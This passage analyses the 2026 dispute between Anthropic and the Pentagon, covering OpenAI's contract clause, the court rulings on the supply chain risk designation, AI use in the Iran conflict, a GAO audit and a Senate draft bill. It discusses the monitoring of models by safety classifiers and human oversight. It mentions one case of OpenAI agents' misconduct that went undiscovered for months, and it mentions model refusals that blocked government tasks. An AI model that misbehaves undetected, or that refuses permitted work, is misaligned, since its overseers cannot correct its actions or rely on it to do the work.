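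The clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the permission that Anthropic had refused. It then requires that use be consistent with "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, find that these conditions barely limit the Pentagon. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful", and the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements. It could probably write the protocols too, since there are no established ones for this technology.

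The next sentence says that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons". This limit covers only cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the sentence does not stop the system from directing a weapon where no such rule applies.

Directive 3000.09, the most relevant policy, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone into an area and a model chooses which vehicle to attack. The Pentagon could argue that the commander exercised judgment by deciding where and when to send the drone, and that nothing required a person to control the choice of vehicle. OpenAI could argue that judgment over the use of force implies control over the target. The published clause does not settle which reading is right because it does not define "human control".

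The word "independently" leaves another gap, because a model that picks a target has arguably not directed the weapon independently if an officer approves the choice after a glance. The rest of the sentence applies the same approach to "other high-stakes decisions" for which the rules require a person's approval. A model would still be allowed to rank targets for an officer.

The clause then requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, citing the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. OpenAI maintains that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon would have to keep to those standards even if it later loosened its rules. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had meant "applicable law" to be the law on the day of signing.

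Howard and Versweyveld think that the contract does not achieve this. They read the sentence as only describing what the directive requires, without making the directive part of the agreement. Lawyers can fix the rules at a certain date with a "freezing clause", mostly found in international investment contracts, but the published text has none. They also cite Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the court took this to include statutes that Congress passed later. In an older case, a railway had promised a couple free travel for life, and the court held that the railway could not keep its promise after Congress banned free passes.

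These cases show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law. They are less relevant to whether the Pentagon could promise to follow a stricter standard than the law requires, because such a promise would leave Congress free to legislate. Howard and Versweyveld's point about the wording is therefore stronger than their precedents. Even if OpenAI is right about the date, the date appears only in the sentence on testing. The sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a looser policy could weaken that limit.

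The question became more pressing in June 2026, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. According to the law firm Crowell, the same order required agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A supplier that insists on the 2023 rules might therefore lose its contract.

OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring. On 2 March the two sides added that the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them through purchased personal data. This covers Amodei's example and applies to surveillance of one person as well as of millions. It does not clearly cover information about Americans that an agency accidentally collects while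 looking for something else. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI's main reply to its critics is that the contract is not its only protection. It provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge" devices, such as a drone's computer. It also runs classifiers, programs that check how people use a model and can flag forbidden uses, and it can update them. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

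These measures give OpenAI a way to check whether the customer is keeping its promises, which Anthropic lacked. Cloud-only deployment also makes some weapons impractical, since an enemy can jam the link between a drone and a distant data centre. But a ground-based air defence system with a reliable connection could still send data to a model and receive a target in return. The classifiers and staff would then have to catch the misuse, which would require information about the data's purpose.

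The safeguards are also hard to reconcile with Michael's case against Anthropic. He feared that a supplier might interfere with its model during an operation. Anthropic could not access its models once they were installed, but OpenAI can change its safety software while the Pentagon is using the system. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, which had agreed to "all lawful purposes". This suggests that the Pentagon cared more about who claimed the right to set limits than about who had the technical power to impose them.

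The Pentagon asked all four contractors for the same permission, as TechRadar reported in February. Much less is public about the terms Google and xAI accepted.

### Who took which side

Several legal experts shared Howard and Versweyveld's view of OpenAI's contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that apart from obeying the law, the Pentagon only really had to follow its own policies, which it can change whenever it wants. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the language after "all lawful use" mostly "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed.

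Anthropic had wide support in its lawsuit against the designation. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting the company from OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity, retired senior military officers, former service secretaries, and former defense secretary Leon Panetta. The only outside brief for the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank.

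That imbalance is weak evidence of how many people agreed with the company's two restrictions, because the case was about Anthropic's punishment. Anthropic accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate terms. OpenAI, which had just taken the deal Anthropic refused, told the government that it opposed the designation.

Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that the military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The blogger CDR Salamander had seen this problem while serving with NATO forces in Kabul, where allied governments restricted what their troops could do. As a result, a district with 2,500 soldiers might have only 100 available for combat. His objection to restrictions set by a company is stronger, because those in Kabul at least came from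 governments.

A former Pentagon official who had worked on AI told Axios (*AI's mass surveillance problem*, 2026) that existing policy on AI and autonomous weapons was sufficient, and that the dispute was "about personalities and politics" more than policy. He noted that Anthropic was willing to help make language models capable of powering autonomous weapons. That fairly describes Anthropic's argument about reliability but leaves out its objection to lawful surveillance.

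Others wanted limits on military AI but did not want a company to set them. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) described a letter arguing that Americans should not have to rely on a private company as the "last line of defense" for their constitutional rights. The letter urged Congress to summon Hegseth, obtain documents on surveillance and autonomous weapons from the Pentagon and all four companies, and require regular reports on the use of AI in classified systems.

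## Courts, wartime use, auditors and Congress, March to December 2026

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March 2026 because Hegseth had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. Challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Lawfare. Anthropic lost there but won before Judge Rita Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco, in a case that contested the other designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

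### Two laws and two results

In March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a measure while a case continues. The government's lawyer had argued that Anthropic showed subversive tendencies by "questioning" how the military used its technology. Lin replied that it was "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, as excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

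Lin ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August, this time on the full evidence, and set the designation aside. Her court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called the record behind the government's actions "slim". Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his authority, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

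On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Much of the difference between this ruling and Lin's comes from the wording of the laws. The law Lin applied concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. The 2018 law covers "any person" who might sabotage an information technology product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use, among other effects. A supplier that openly refuses a contract term is hard to call an adversary, but it does count as a person. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

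### What "manipulate" means

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, which can deny the Pentagon use of the product. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The D.C. Circuit also noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once.

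Anthropic had argued that it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a better reason than the fear of sudden sabotage, but every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training is enough to create a supply chain risk, the definition covers every developer.

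Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "otherwise manipulate" more narrowly in light of the words around it. Sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions are hostile acts, so she thought the phrase should cover other acts of that kind, which she described as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also thought the law's history showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". She concluded that the law does not reach a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

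The text offers some support to both sides. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others may not require malice. But "otherwise" usually introduces more examples of what came before, and reading "manipulate" broadly would make the more specific verbs almost redundant. Henderson's reading also fits the name "supply chain risk" better, since people do not normally use that term for a disagreement over a licence.

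The practical consequences also support her reading. OpenAI can update its safety classifiers while the Pentagon is using its models, and that power seems to meet the majority's definition as easily as Claude's training does. Henderson warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

The law also requires the secretary, before excluding a supplier, to find in writing that the step is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are "not reasonably available". The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's possible use of Claude. This makes the second requirement fairly weak, because a clean break will nearly always be quicker than a detailed inquiry.

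The government itself had described a narrower exclusion in the case before Lin. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system. This is hard to reconcile with a serious fear of sabotage, since a manipulated model could put faults into that software.

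The majority's strongest practical argument applies even without sabotage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) had likewise argued that a supplier's power to withhold technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. That is true, and it is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. The judges disagreed over whether it also justifies a formal security designation.

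### Free speech and notice

The courts also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, which the different wording of the two laws does not explain. Lin found unlawful retaliation. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion.

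Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for safety restrictions since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article calling for limits on AI-powered weapons in democracies, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted against the company only after he publicly refused the "all lawful uses" term. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post the next day, but the majority read the post as mainly about the refusal.

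The timeline is good evidence that the contract term triggered the designation, but it explains less well why the response went so far. Lin was also reviewing a government-wide ban and an order covering contractors' work unrelated to the military. A concern about military software cannot easily justify either measure, which makes a punitive motive more plausible. The D.C. Circuit had only the Pentagon's own supply chain to consider. Henderson did not reach the free speech question because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion.

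Anthropic also complained that it got no chance to respond beforehand. The 2018 law normally requires advance notice but allows a delay for urgent national security reasons. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, and Hegseth rejected the company's response on 3 June. The majority therefore held that any earlier error had done no harm. However, a supplier may have little chance of persuading an official who has already announced his decision, and an earlier hearing might have been more useful.

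### The rehearing request and Claude's removal

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that the decision conflicts with earlier precedent and with Lin's ruling.

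Before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The article cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the court is willing to overrule its own panels on such questions. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court does so here.

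It is less clear how much of Claude remains in the Pentagon's systems. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and began the removal, but in April the administration was reportedly obeying Lin's injunction and letting employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The CDAO left Claude out when it expanded its office AI portal on 31 August, but the model may still be in classified systems or contractors' software, where replacing it would be harder.

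### AI in the Iran war

The war with Iran had already affected the litigation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

The military has confirmed that it used AI in the Iran conflict and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. News reports also said that the military had used Claude through the Maven Smart System. This is plausible, since Palantir's software had already used Claude in the Maduro raid, and Trump's six-month phase-out would have allowed it. Anthropic complained to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was demanding continued supply while telling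 contractors that the same product was a security risk.

Maven automatically finds and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. A language model connected to Maven could do anything from summarising reports to ranking targets. Public evidence does not establish which of these jobs Claude did in Iran, or whether officers attacked a target because Claude recommended it.

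The statement that humans made the final decisions could be true without showing how much control they had. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets and an officer approves 95 of them after a few seconds each. The officer has made every final decision, but automation bias may have led them to accept the software's mistakes. The statement would also be true if the officer had spent an hour on each target and rejected half. To judge how much control people had, outsiders would need to know how long the reviews took, how many proposals the officers rejected, and what other evidence they checked.

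The same information is missing for the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. It is not publicly established whether Claude or any other AI system helped select that target. Amodei commented on the strike in June, but Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so its records could not show whether the model was involved. An investigator would need the military's records of how the site got onto a target list, what the software displayed about it, and what officers did to confirm it. Without those records, neither the strike nor the military's general assurance shows whether the model failed or worked.

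### The October 2026 audit

GAO's report of 14 October examined the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, which is meant to speed up the adoption of military AI by making it safe and trustworthy. The CDAO leads the programme through its Responsible AI Division, whose job includes assessment, testing and monitoring. The armed services and defence agencies do most of the work.

The division, one part of the CDAO, had ten authorised posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three as of February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the office told the auditors that it was unlikely to fill the rest while it reorganised under the research and engineering chief. By April, 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were still incomplete.

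The council that coordinates the programme, the main forum for raising shared problems, had also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, the CDAO signed its four frontier AI contracts, its largest commitment to these models. The contracts may still have gone through safety review. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with.

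GAO also surveyed ten military organisations about one AI project each. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies. But four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). The Pentagon counted 378 AI projects in February, and GAO did not choose its ten to represent the rest, so the survey cannot show how common these problems are.

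Two of the individual answers bear on frontier models. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where some of the riskiest uses are likely to be. The Air Force said that suppliers disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Wallin had proposed contracts that require suppliers to share such information, and the Air Force's answer suggests that they are needed.

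GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council, setting out its duties and how often it meets, and that it address the division's staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email but set no public date for filling the seven posts. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which were still open in May.

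Hegseth's January strategy had meanwhile redefined Responsible AI, according to GAO, as using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. A fully staffed division would therefore apply a policy that treats suppliers' restrictions as a defect. It could still test whether a model works, which is more urgent now that the Pentagon has halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created that office in the 1980s to judge weapons independently of the people buying them. The CDAO's division cannot fully provide that independence, because it belongs to an office whose purpose is to get AI adopted.

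### The Senate's draft

In June 2026 a Senate committee put several rules on military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. The rules would require human judgment over the use of force, a way for people to intervene in or stop a system's operation, and criteria for testing. The draft would also create a repository of AI incidents and forbid AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons.

The first rule resembles Directive 3000.09, but only Congress could change it once it became law, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. That difference matters more because Trump ordered a revision of the directive in the same month. A law would also narrow the "any lawful use" contracts without a new negotiation, because a use that Congress forbids is no longer lawful. It would address the Pentagon's complaint about unelected suppliers, since senators would be setting the limits. It would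 address only part of Anthropic's complaint, since none of these rules covers mass surveillance.

The power to intervene is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. An operator can stop a drone that circles for an hour, but may not have time to stop an interceptor that fires within seconds. The testing criteria therefore matter at least as much as the ability to intervene.

The incident repository may be the most valuable part of the draft. OpenAI took months to discover some of its agents' misconduct, and the Pentagon's services could each run into the same fault without knowing the others had seen it. A shared record would let them compare cases. It would work best if it covered near misses and incidents involving software that only advises, such as a model that ranks targets, because that software falls outside the directive's weapons review.

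The nuclear ban clearly covers the decision itself, but a model could apparently still analyse warning data or recommend a response to the person who decides. In Payne's simulated crises, models gave aggressive answers under some deadlines, and a president with a few minutes to act might find such advice hard to dismiss. Banning all analytical software would also have a drawback, since the software might catch a false alarm that a tired crew had missed.

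The draft would give the Arms Control Association only part of what it wants. It would be binding, but it would require human judgment rather than "meaningful human control". As a national law, it would not bind other countries, and a later Congress could repeal it. The rules will take effect only if both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

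On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in regular use. He also announced Project Meridian, a study led by Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Bot Mutiny reports that former defence officials told The Intercept the plans were ripe for waste, fraud and abuse.

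Their concern is reasonable, because two of the study's leaders have companies that could profit from its advice. Musk's xAI holds one of the CDAO's four contracts, and Anduril sells autonomous weapons. A single command could also improve safety by training specialist operators and pooling lessons the services now keep separately. Much would depend on whether its commander could consult independent testers and had the authority to reject unreliable systems.
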